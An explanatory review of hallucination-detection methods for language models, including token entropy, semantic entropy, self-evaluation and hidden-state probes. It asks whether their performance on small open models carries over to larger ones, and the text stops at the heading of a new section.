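# Do hallucination-detection signals found in small models transfer to frontier models?

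## The signals, how they are scored, and what transfer would mean

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one and appends it to the text. This process does not check the text against the world, and models often produce fluent sentences that are false or unsupported, called hallucinations. Hallucination detection means flagging these automatically. Many methods do so without looking anything up, by computing a number, the detection signal, from the model or its outputs. The signal should be higher when the output is wrong.

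Researchers develop most of these methods on open models with a few billion parameters (the network's adjustable numbers), because such models need little compute and their internals are open to inspection. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, are much larger and have gone through far more training after the initial phase. They are also usually closed, so outsiders see little besides the text. Whether a signal found in small open models still works in frontier models has to be tested, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as a hallucination, how detectors are scored, and what "still works" means.

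### What the studies count as a hallucination

Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) note in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* that hallucination has no universally accepted definition. They avoided this problem by training their own models from scratch on a database of subject–predicate–object facts, so that they could unambiguously count a completed fact as a hallucination if it had no match in the training data. Hardly anyone else has that much control over the training data, so researchers usually use a cruder method. They ask a model questions with known answers, compare its answers with the reference answers, and treat every wrong one as a hallucination.

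The term "hallucination" covers errors with quite different causes. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., 2024) singles out confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Its example is a model that, given the same question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, sometimes answers correctly (KRAS G12C) and sometimes incorrectly (KRAS G12D). A blog post of the same title from the same Oxford group, OATML, suggests checking for confabulation by asking again with a different random seed and seeing whether the answer changes. This test doesn't catch a popular misconception that the model has learned from its training data, because the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

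Papers use "confabulation" in two nearly opposite senses. The older sense, which *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* and other work keep, is answers that vary between samples. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use the word for an error that persists through every rewording of the question and every change of sampling settings they tried. "Unstable guess" is a safer term for the first sense, and "stable error" for the second.

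Kim and colleagues also audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought hallucination should be kept separate from openly expressed uncertainty, but four had done so in their own work. The distinction affects scoring because a detector can score well on errors that a different prompt would have exposed. The team ran seven uncertainty-based detectors on two open models (8 and 12 billion parameters). The average score was highest, at 0.57, on questions where the model would say something like "I don't know" if the instructions invited it, compared with 0.42 on confident errors.

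Labels are another weak point, since software usually decides which answers are wrong. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) tested the same four detectors on two sets of questions. The detectors did reasonably well on the trivia set, which was scored by matching against reference answers, but performed at about chance on TruthfulQA, a set built around popular misconceptions. Mittal and Mittal blame the labelling software, which marked around 60% of the answers as correct when models of that size normally get under 30% right. They are probably right that the software mislabelled answers, but one would also expect misconceptions to produce stable errors, which most of these detectors cannot catch. The experiment therefore does not fully show how much of the poor result came from the labels and how much from the detectors.

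### The signals, step by step

Token probability is the signal that takes the least compute, because the model has already computed a probability for each token it wrote. A detector can average the negative logarithms of these probabilities over the answer, or use only the least likely token. A related quantity is the entropy of the next-token distribution, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which is high when the model spreads its probability widely. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about the Bank of Canada and interest rates in which the next word is "raise" with probability 0.6, "cut" with 0.3 and "hold" with 0.1, so the entropy is about 0.90. The weakness of this approach is that it doesn't separate doubt about wording from doubt about the fact, since "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris"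 compete for probability although they are the same answer.

Sample dispersion avoids this by comparing whole answers. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) is based on the idea that a model will repeat a fact it has learned across samples, while invented details will vary. GPT-3 wrote 238 short biographical passages, and 20 more versions of each were sampled at random. The method scores each sentence of the original by how little the other versions support it. In one variant, a second model trained on natural language inference (deciding whether one text implies or contradicts another) estimates the probability of a contradiction. In the variant that did best, a language model answers yes or no to whether each sample supports the sentence. The method needs only text, so it works on closed models.

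Farquhar and colleagues use semantic entropy to measure dispersion as a single number per question. They sample several answers (ten in their experiments) and group them by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question. They then add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and compute the entropy over the groups. If token probabilities are unavailable, a discrete version uses each group's share of the samples instead and performs about as well.

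Suppose ten answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" come out as five for Canberra, three for Sydney and two for Melbourne. The discrete semantic entropy is

$$-(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03$$

nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. Ten times Canberra gives 0. Ten times Sydney also gives 0. That last line is the central limitation of everything based on dispersion, and the inventors of the method have been open about it. In the announcement by the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar said: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." (Later work calls a wrong answer that the model repeats in every sample a self-consistent error.)

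Grouping answers by meaning can also go wrong. In one case Farquhar and colleagues describe, the software put "1 October 1998" and "1998" in separate groups and so overstated the uncertainty. The method also takes roughly ten times as much computation as simply answering the question, according to OATML.

Another approach is to ask the model whether its own answer is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tested this on models of up to 52 billion parameters. They had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its proposed answer with two options, (A) True and (B) False. The signal, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to (A). Listing several of the model's other sampled answers as "brainstormed ideas" before asking about one of them helped considerably on short-answer tasks. Researchers can also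 have the model write out its confidence as a number. Any such figure is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, which is a separate property from telling right answers from wrong ones.

A probe estimates whether an answer is wrong from the network's internal activity. While processing a token, each layer of the network produces a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers. To build a probe, researchers run the model on many questions, store the hidden state at a chosen layer and token (often the last of the answer), label each answer right or wrong, and fit a simple classifier, usually logistic regression. The classifier learns a weight for each number in the hidden state, and the weighted sum, converted to a value between 0 and 1, is the estimated probability of an error. Once the probe is trained, checking an answer takes almost no extra computation. However, the method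 requires access to the hidden states and a set of labelled answers, and the classifier may learn features specific to its training questions.

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes without labelled answers. For each question, they generated one answer and stored its hidden state, then sampled ten more answers and computed their semantic entropy. They split the questions into high- and low-entropy groups at the cutoff that minimized variation within the groups, and trained a logistic regression to predict a question's group from the stored hidden state. Once trained, the probe needs no sampling. Compared with probes trained directly on whether answers were right or wrong, the semantic entropy probes did about as well on familiar kinds of question and better on unfamiliar ones, by 2 to 10 points on a 100-point scale depending on the model. They performed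 worse than the sampling methods they approximate. Because they are trained on how much the model's answers vary, a question answered "Sydney" all ten times is labelled low risk in the training data, even if that answer is wrong.

### Base models and post-training

All of these signals measure a model's probabilities or hidden states, and training alters both. A base model is trained only to predict the next token over a huge body of text, so when given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions. Post-training makes it an assistant, generally starting with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people then compare pairs of replies, a second network learns to predict which they prefer, and the developers adjust the model towards replies that this network scores highly. Direct preference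 optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without the second network. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Kadavath and colleagues worked almost entirely with base models, and remarked that reinforcement learning tends to collapse a model's predictions towards whatever earned the most reward. If ten samples agree because training made the model's answers less varied, their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

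### Scoring a detector

The standard score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of model and task, against 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning, and 0.687 for a probe. Their labels counted every wrong answer, including stable errors, which the model repeats consistently and semantic entropy is not designed to detect.

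AUROC measures how well a detector's scores order outputs. Using the detector also requires choosing a cutoff above which it raises a flag, and this separate decision can introduce its own errors. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), for instance, reports accuracy for probes at a fixed cutoff of 0.5 but for competing methods at a cutoff optimised for each. Those accuracies are therefore not directly comparable, but the study's AUROCs, which don't depend on a cutoff, are.

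Once there is a cutoff, recall is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged answers that really are wrong. Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. Take a detector that catches 80% of wrong answers and also flags 10% of right ones, and give it 10,000 answers:

| Error rate | Wrong answers | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Precision |
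|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,000 | 500 | 89% |
| 5% | 500 | 400 | 950 | 30% |
| 1% | 100 | 80 | 990 | 7% |

The detector is the same in every row, and so is its AUROC, because AUROC compares one wrong answer with one right answer and doesn't depend on how many there are of each. But the share of flags that are false alarms rises as the error rate falls. At an error rate of 1%, 13 of every 14 flags are false alarms. For half the flags to be correct, the detector would have to cut its false flags from 10% of right answers to about 0.8% without missing any more errors. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes on the same questions, so it moves down this table even if the signal is as good as before.

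Some studies therefore report AUC-PR, the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cutoff varies. AUC-PR does reflect how rare errors are, but its baseline also changes, because a detector that guesses at random scores the error rate. In the *SelfCheckGPT* experiment, 73% of GPT-3's sentences contained an error, so random guessing scored 0.73. Average token probability scored 0.83, a modest gain, and the best sampling variant scored 0.93. Comparing AUC-PR between a weak model and a strong one confuses how well the signal separates errors with how many errors there are.

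Plain accuracy is worse, because at a 1% error rate a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate. Hron and colleagues encountered a milder form of this problem. Detection accuracy rose as their language models grew, but the larger models also hallucinated less, so the rise could not be credited to the detector.

### Four things "transfer" could mean

People who say that a detection method "transfers" to larger models may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

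The weakest claim of transfer is that the same method also works on the larger model when repeated there with new samples or a newly trained probe. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) tested this on 25 open models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, training fresh probes for each. AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.91 for models under 2 billion parameters and close to 0.98 for the largest. The paper says that models above 400 billion parameters remain unverified. Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy's score barely changed from 7 to 70 billion parameters, staying between 0.78 and 0.81, while P(True) seemed to improve with size. Outsiders can check this kind of transfer on closed models for sampling methods but not for probes.

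A separate claim is that detectors keep their ranking, so the method that performs best on small models also performs best on large ones. Anyone who picks a detector from a published leaderboard relies on this. Mittal and Mittal found that the ranking can change even between two models of the same size. On Llama-3.2-3B, a simple word-overlap score came first and semantic entropy last, while on Qwen2.5-3B, semantic entropy came first and word overlap third. The rank correlation was −0.80, but with only four detectors, a random ordering would produce a value at least that low one time in six. The models also got only 5 to 12 of the 200 questions right, so the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. The result therefore gives only some reason to doubt that rankings are stable.

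Transfer could also mean that a fitted detector or a cutoff carries over unchanged. This is usually impossible for a probe moved between models, because its weights apply to the numbers in one network's hidden state, which have no counterparts in another's. A probe can also fail to carry over within one model. Lee and colleagues trained one on benchmark replies already labelled as factual or hallucinated. In a small pilot on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it reached an AUROC of 0.943 on such replies. But when they took the direction in hidden-state space that separated the two classes and applied it to text the model had generated itself, AUROC fell to 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. A cutoff is more dangerous because it is just a number and so is easier to reuse. Suppose a team flags every question on which a small model's semantic entropy is above 0.6. If a heavily post-trained model splits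 its answers nine to one on questions where the small model split them five, three and two, the entropy drops from 1.03 to 0.33. The old cutoff would miss all of those questions, even though the ordering of questions, and therefore the AUROC, could be just as good as before.

Finally, a small open model might serve as a surrogate that judges text written by a larger closed model, which would get round the lack of access to the larger model. Manakul and colleagues used LLaMA-30B to compute token probabilities for GPT-3's sentences. The average-probability score had an AUC-PR of 0.75, compared with 0.83 using GPT-3's own probabilities and 0.73 for guessing. An entropy score from the same surrogate did better, at 0.81. Pesaranghader and Li point out that a surrogate's entropy measures the surrogate's own uncertainty about the text, while the model that wrote it may have been uncertain about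 other things. The difference between the models can also be useful. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) trains its probe on the hidden states of a second model reading the first one's answers, and detects stable errors better than with the first model alone.

### Three views

The literature supports three positions on how detection changes as models grow. The first is that it gets easier, because larger models separate right from wrong answers more cleanly in their hidden states and are better at assessing their own answers. The second, held by Hron and colleagues among others, is that it gets harder, because growth removes many errors and those that remain are harder to detect. The third is that size matters less than the model family, the detection method and the type of question.

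## The case that detection gets easier as models grow

The best evidence for this view comes from probes. A probe can separate true statements from false ones only if the network's internal activity differs between the two, and a network that has learned more facts should show a difference for more statements. If a small model never learned which branch of the military someone served in, its hidden states should not distinguish the right branch from the wrong one. Measurements on statements that researchers prepared mostly support this, in models of up to about 70 billion parameters. There is less evidence from text that models wrote themselves, and it is less consistent.

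### Probes on prepared statements

Wu and Wei (2026) made the most systematic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, training probes on 20 base models from five families. They took short factual statements from a public database and paired each with a false version, replacing the answer with one that is true of someone else. For example, they paired "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" with a version ending in "United States Marine Corps". The two versions are otherwise identical, so a probe can't succeed by picking up on topic or style. They trained each probe on between 32 and a million labelled statements.

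Wu and Wei measured probe error, which is 1 − AUROC. They preferred it because AUROC can't go above 1, so improvements near the top look smaller than they are. With a million labels, the error on the seven Qwen2.5 models fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion. A power law fits the seven points closely:

$$E(N) = 0.15\,N^{-0.22}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. Doubling $N$ multiplies the error by $2^{-0.22} \approx 0.86$, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by about 0.60.

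The number of labels, $D$, matters too, and it matters more for small models. Wu and Wei's second formula starts at an error of 0.5 (guessing) and falls towards $E(N)$ as labels accumulate:

$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \bigl(0.5 - E(N)\bigr)\,\frac{3400}{3400 + D\sqrt{N}}$$

Because of the factor $\sqrt{N}$, the same number of labels gives a higher AUROC on a larger model. With 400 labels, the formula gives an AUROC of about 0.60 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.72 for a 72-billion-parameter model. With a million labels, it gives 0.90 and 0.94. A probe study with only a few hundred labels can therefore badly understate how much information the hidden states contain.

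Both formulas held in all five families, but the constants differed a lot between them. Each doubling in size multiplied the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 and by 0.93 in Ministral-3. At those rates, a tenfold increase in size removes 60% of the error in Qwen3.5 and about 21% in Ministral-3. Applying the trend from one family to another could therefore give very inaccurate predictions.

Wu and Wei also tested whether small models predict larger ones. They fitted the formulas to the smaller models in a family and used them to predict the error of the next size up, on several tasks that included recognising harmful requests. The prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. This is useful to a team about to move up one size, but it is weaker support for a claim about frontier models. The next size up is usually only two or three times larger, and 0.02 is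 more than a third of the error at 72 billion parameters. Extrapolating from the Qwen2.5 models to 400 billion parameters gives an error of about 0.04, but nobody has checked that figure. The evidence is also limited to base models, which all 20 of the tested models were.

Lee and colleagues cover post-training better, since 22 of their 25 models are instruction-tuned. They too used prepared text, and their rise to nearly 0.98 at 70 billion parameters comes from one dataset, TruthfulQA. On two sets of conversational replies the scores start higher and gain less, as the AUROCs for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models show:

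| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-Dialogue | FaithDial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.890 | 0.938 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.931 | 0.960 | 0.947 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.970 | 0.953 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.979 | 0.965 | 0.969 |

Lee and colleagues describe a monotonic increase in detection scores with model size in every family, which slightly overstates the results. On HaluEval-Dialogue, the 70-billion-parameter model scores slightly below the 8-billion one, and Qwen2.5 falls from 0.972 at 14 billion to 0.968 at 32 billion. These differences are small enough to be noise, or scores on this dataset may already be near their maximum.

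Probes can also score high on prepared text by detecting something other than truth. Wu and Wei built their own data partly because, in many public safety datasets, the words alone reveal the label and probes reach their maximum score after a few dozen examples. It is unclear whether this affects the benchmarks in Lee and colleagues' study. Lee and colleagues did rule out reply length as a shortcut, since it scored only 0.51 to 0.61 on its own.

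Instruction tuning barely changed the probes' performance. Averaged over the three datasets, AUROC rose from 0.951 to 0.959 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.952 to 0.958 on Mistral-7B, and barely moved on Qwen2.5-7B. These results suggest that ordinary instruction tuning doesn't destroy the signal, which is useful for the question of transfer. They are weaker support for Lee and colleagues' claim that tuning "crystallizes" it.

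Model size also seems to help probes detect another kind of error, text that contradicts a source document. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) reports F1, a score that combines precision and recall, for such probes. On a synthetic set of contradictions, F1 was 0.70 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.84 for Gemma-2-27B. On news summaries, it was already 0.98 for Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.78 for the much smaller GPT-2 Small.

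All of these experiments support the weakest claim of transfer, that a new probe trained on a larger model separates prepared true and false statements about as well as one trained on a smaller model, or better. None of them tests whether a probe or cutoff from the small model still works on the large one.

### A shift between two averages

Lee and colleagues also examined what their probes were reading, and found something very simple. Take the average hidden state over all factual replies, $\mu_0$, and the average over all hallucinated ones, $\mu_1$. The difference between them,

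$$\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0,$$

is a direction in the space of hidden states. Each reply then gets a single score, which is how far its hidden state lies along $\delta$. Across three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets, this score alone reached an average AUROC of 0.834. A properly tuned logistic regression on all of the roughly 4,000 numbers in the hidden state reached 0.952.

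The shift accounts for less than 3% of the total variation in the hidden states, most of which is unrelated to whether the reply is factual. This is why the full classifier does better than the shift alone. Many of the numbers in a hidden state vary together, and some vary a lot for unrelated reasons, so a good classifier should give those less weight. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical statistical method, does this by using the direction $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ instead of $\delta$, where $\Sigma$ is the matrix that records how the numbers vary together within each class.

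$\Sigma$ is hard to estimate with thousands of dimensions. A version of the method that pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix scored 0.920, closing 73% of the gap between the shift and the full classifier. Replacing logistic regression with a small neural network, which can draw curved boundaries, changed the score by at most 0.002, so elaborate probes gain almost nothing over simple ones on this kind of data.

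When Lee and colleagues removed the shift $\delta$ from the hidden states, AUROC fell to 0.499. This is weak evidence for their conclusion that the shift is necessary for detection, because the same thing would happen with any data. Once two classes have the same average, logistic regression can't reduce its training loss by giving weight to any direction, so it ends up guessing. Better evidence is that the shift alone gave an AUROC of 0.834 and that the neural network did no better than a linear probe.

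A signal this simple helps anyone who has to build a new probe for each new model. Lee and colleagues also infer that the shift becomes more prominent as models grow, but they analyzed the signal in detail only in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For larger models, they report only the overall performance of linear probes.

### When the model writes the text

In all of these experiments, the model reads text from elsewhere. A detector in use has to judge text that the model has just written, where any mistakes are the model's own. Many of the false statements in a benchmark are ones the model would never have produced.

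This problem showed up in Lee and colleagues' pilot on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. AUROC fell from 0.943 for a full probe on prepared replies to 0.477, about chance, for the shift alone on the model's own answers to TruthfulQA. The change of method explains some of that fall, but the shift alone had scored 0.815 on prepared TruthfulQA replies with the base version of the same model, so the fall is still large. When the researchers recomputed the shift from the model's own answers, the new direction was almost at right angles to the old one (a cosine of −0.095, where 1 would mean the same direction).

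The pilot is evidence that a direction fitted on prepared text doesn't transfer to text the model generates. Hidden states may still contain a signal during generation, and a new probe trained on the model's own answers might detect it. Several groups have trained such probes, with mixed results.

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) report the least encouraging figures. They had seven models answer 500 TriviaQA questions and trained probes on the hidden states just before the answer and at its first four tokens. They compared the probes with output confidence, a length-adjusted score computed from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote.

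| Model | Parameters | Questions answered correctly | Probe AUROC | Confidence AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 13.2% | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 9.6% | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 21.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 33.3% | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 29.3% | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 43.8% | 0.660 | 0.761 |
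| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 64.1% | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Roy and colleagues conclude that probes are near chance in models below 400 million parameters. That fits Pythia-160M but not GPT-2 Small, the smallest model of all, whose probe scored slightly higher than those of both 7-billion models. Nor is there a steady rise afterwards, since the best probe score belongs to a model of 1.4 billion parameters. From 410 million parameters upwards, plain confidence beats the probe every time, by 0.101 on Pythia-6.9B and 0.081 on Qwen2.5-7B. (The abstract puts the largest gap at 0.157, which doesn't match these scores.)

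In this experiment, confidence becomes a better signal for detecting hallucinations as models grow. Its score rises from about 0.6 in the two smallest models to about 0.75 in the two largest. This gives some support to the idea that detection gets easier with size, though the improvement is in a signal that needs no probe. Other researchers have found that calibration, a separate property, also improves with size.

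One likely reason the probes did so badly is that they had few labels. Each probe learned from 400 examples, because a fifth of the 500 questions were held back for testing, and Pythia-160M answered fewer than 50 of the 500 correctly. With that many labels, Wu and Wei's formula gives about 0.60 for a 7-billion-parameter model. They fitted the formula to a different task and a different kind of probe, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it shows how a probe on a model that size could score poorly for lack of data.

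The other likely reason is which token the probe read. Earlier studies had mostly used the last token of the question or of the reply. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer freely and compared probes at different tokens. They used a language model to find the exact answer within each reply and read the hidden state there. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", for example, the exact answer is "Hartford", the word that makes the reply right or wrong.

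On Mistral-7B-Instruct's answers to TriviaQA, a probe at the last token of the reply scored 0.71, and one at the exact answer scored 0.85. The best score from output probabilities, which used the least likely token of the exact answer, was 0.75, so whether probes did better than output probabilities depended on the token probed. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the gap was smaller, with 0.83 for the exact-answer probe and 0.79 for output probabilities. On sentences that test for gender bias in working out whom a pronoun refers to, the probe scored 0.92 and 0.93 in the two models, while no score from output probabilities exceeded 0.61.

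Roy and colleagues argue that probes still have one advantage over confidence because they can flag a problem before the model writes anything. That is true, although the score at that point was modest (0.630 for Qwen2.5-7B). Orgad and colleagues also found a usable signal at the end of the question, scoring 0.76 on TriviaQA for Mistral-7B-Instruct. A signal this early can only indicate whether the model is likely to answer well, since the answer doesn't exist yet.

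Another experiment by Orgad and colleagues directly supports the premise behind the optimistic view, that hidden states contain information about truth that the output lacks. They sampled 30 answers to each question and selected the one the probe rated most likely to be correct. This raised accuracy most where the model had no preference for the correct answer, by 30 to 40 points in some categories. In those cases, the model usually gave a different answer even though it could produce the correct one and its hidden states indicated that the correct one was better.

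Probes were less successful with mistakes that the model repeats. A separate set of probes was used to predict, from a single answer, what kind of question the model was facing. These probes scored 0.84 to 0.90 at identifying questions on which the model would give more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 at identifying those on which it would give the same wrong answer at least half the time. The scores reflect how well the probes told one kind of behaviour from all the others, so they don't directly measure error detection. But they suggest that hidden states indicate indecision more clearly than settled mistakes.

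It also remains unclear whether probes detect the cause of an error or only something that tends to accompany it. If the direction a probe finds were part of the cause, pushing the hidden state along it should correct some wrong answers. Roy and colleagues tried this at six strengths on all seven models and corrected none. They intervened at one layer and one position at a time, and a broader intervention might have worked. Lee and colleagues report that removing their shift direction made Qwen2.5-7B more truthful on TruthfulQA, but the model only had to choose between supplied answers. A signal that merely accompanies errors might not transfer, because it could stop predicting them when developers train a model differently.

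### From one kind of question to another

A probe that works well on trivia may have learned something about truth in general or only about trivia. Orgad and colleagues tested this by training a probe on each of ten datasets and applying it to the other nine. The datasets included trivia, mathematics, film reviews and common-sense reasoning, and the models generated all the answers.

Most of the resulting scores were above 0.5, but that doesn't show a general ability. Orgad and colleagues counted a score of 0.3 as 0.7, on the grounds that a reversed signal is still a signal, so no score could fall below 0.5. When they subtracted what output probabilities alone could achieve on each dataset, little of the apparent transfer remained. Probes transferred usefully between datasets that call for similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Between other datasets, they rarely beat the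 output probabilities, which the model computes anyway. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several separate representations of truth, each tied to a skill.

Lee and colleagues found the same problem with prepared text. The shift directions from their three datasets were close to perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.12. When they split TruthfulQA in two by question category, the directions from the two halves were nearly the same, with a cosine of 0.85. They take this as a sign that different types of hallucination leave different traces, not that the probes learned quirks of each dataset. But such quirks would produce the same pattern, because the two halves of TruthfulQA also share a format and authors.

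Whichever explanation is right, probes need new labels for new material. On Mistral-7B, Lee and colleagues took probes trained on one dataset and adapted them with 500 labelled examples from another. The adapted probes scored 0.70 on average, compared with 0.93 for probes trained directly on the target dataset.

A probe trained on one kind of text often fails on another, even within the same model. This only partly weakens the optimistic view, which concerns new probes trained on larger models. But it does mean that the high scores at 70 billion parameters apply to the kinds of text those probes were trained on and may not hold for others. Larger models might represent truth in a more unified way, which would let one probe work across many tasks, but Orgad and colleagues studied only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Lee and colleagues measured transfer only in that range.

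### Long answers at 70 billion parameters

The strongest evidence on generated text comes from *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). They trained probes to flag invented names, dates, citations and similar details as a model writes replies of several paragraphs that mix correct and invented details. The labels came from Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with access to web search, which picked out and checked each detail of these kinds, correct or invented. The probe scores every token, and a detail's score is the highest among its tokens.

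They trained two versions: an ordinary linear probe and one that adds LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights inside the network's layers that learn along with the probe. The LoRA probe can therefore alter the hidden states to make errors easier to detect. It can also alter what the model writes, but on the 8-billion-parameter model, a penalty for changing the output nearly eliminated this while reducing detection performance only slightly.

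Obeso and colleagues ran the same tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, both instruction-tuned. The AUROCs below are for long factual replies and for short TriviaQA answers:

| Signal | Long replies, 8B | Long replies, 70B | TriviaQA, 8B | TriviaQA, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.742 | 0.712 | 0.938 | 0.842 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.719 | 0.714 | 0.910 | 0.810 |
| Linear probe | 0.854 | 0.867 | 0.918 | 0.948 |
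| LoRA probe | 0.894 | 0.905 | 0.965 | 0.983 |

On long replies from the 70-billion-parameter model, the LoRA probe scored 0.90, the plain linear probe 0.87 and semantic entropy 0.71. Semantic entropy was at some disadvantage because its inventors designed it for short answers. Obeso and colleagues adapted it by cutting the reply off just before each detail, sampling ten continuations and measuring how much they differed in meaning. Still, the probes also beat semantic entropy by a wide margin on medical questions that were not in their training data, where the linear probe scored 0.86 at 8 billion parameters and 0.87 at 70 billion.

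This answers the main doubt that Lee and colleagues' pilot raises. A probe can find errors in text that a 70-billion-parameter, instruction-tuned model wrote itself, if the probe was trained on such text. Here too, transfer means repeating the method on a larger model, but the conditions are much closer to real use than pairs of prepared statements are.

However, the improvement with size is smaller than the prepared statements would suggest. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters removed about 37% of the linear probe's error on TriviaQA, roughly what Wu and Wei's formula for Qwen2.5 would give, but only 9% on the long replies. Part of the reason may be errors in the labels, which limit how well any detector can score. In a test with 904 planted mistakes, the labelling procedure caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged about 16% of the correct details. The two models also wrote different replies,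 and the larger one's mistakes may have been harder to spot. It's hard to conclude more from only two sizes of closely related models.

The trivia columns also show that the ranking of detectors may not transfer from small models to large ones. Token entropy beats the linear probe at 8 billion parameters but loses to it by more than 0.1 at 70 billion. A team that compared the two on the small model would have picked the wrong one for the large model. Both uncertainty measures lost about 0.1 on TriviaQA as the model grew, while both probes improved. These results therefore support the optimistic view for probes but not for uncertainty measures.

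Obeso and colleagues sampled five answers to each trivia question and kept only the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time. The larger model was therefore tested on a different selection of questions, and it may tend to repeat the same mistake on those it got wrong all five times, which would hurt semantic entropy in particular. The selection also excludes borderline cases, so all the trivia scores are probably higher than they would be on ordinary questions.

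The probes generalised better than Orgad and colleagues' findings would lead one to expect. Without any training on mathematics, the linear probe scored 0.85 on the 8-billion model's solutions to competition problems and 0.86 on the 70-billion model's. Orgad and colleagues had noticed some unexplained transfer from trivia to mathematics themselves. The amount and variety of training data may also have helped, since the main probes learned from about 25,000 replies by five different models. (Obeso and colleagues found that labelled text from one model can serve to train a probe on another.)

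However, on the 8-billion-parameter model, linear probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long replies than probes trained on long replies, and adding more trivia didn't close the gap. Probes trained on long replies lost less than 0.05 when tested on short answers. Most validation of detectors uses short questions because they are easy to mark, which is a reason to distrust the results for models that mainly write long answers.

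*Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Shin, 2026), a set of slides about a 2025 paper of the same title, describes how Jiatong Han, Neil Band and colleagues detect hallucinations in long replies. A second language model splits the reply into single claims, and a probe then reads the hidden state for each claim. The hidden state can come from the model that wrote the reply or from a smaller one. An automatic fact-checker labels the claims used in training but isn't needed after that. Han and colleagues report that this works about as well as methods that sample many replies, while needing only one.

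Their approach falls between using prepared statements and using a model's own text. The claims come from what the model wrote, so the probe trains on the model's own mistakes. But it reads each claim as a short, separate statement, much like the sentences in a benchmark. That could avoid part of the mismatch in Lee and colleagues' pilot, but the probe has to wait until there is a complete claim to extract.

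Obeso and colleagues also asked each model whether a given sentence in its reply contained a hallucination. This worked fairly well on trivia, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89 across the two models, but on long replies the AUROCs fell to between 0.58 and 0.68. The larger model was substantially better at it, which fits the view that detection gets easier as models grow. However, at both sizes the hidden states contained far more usable information about hallucinations in long replies than the model's answers did.

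Even the best of these detectors may not be good enough to rely on. With a cutoff that flags 10% of the correct details in long replies, the LoRA probe on the 70-billion-parameter model catches 72% of the invented ones. If 5% of the details were invented, only about 27% of its flags would be right. Obeso and colleagues also made the model decline to answer whenever a probe's score rose too high, and tested this on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The share of attempted answers that were correct rose from 28% to 50%, but the share of questions attempted fell from 76% to 19%, so the model gave fewer than half as many correct answers as before.

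## The case that larger models' remaining errors are harder to detect

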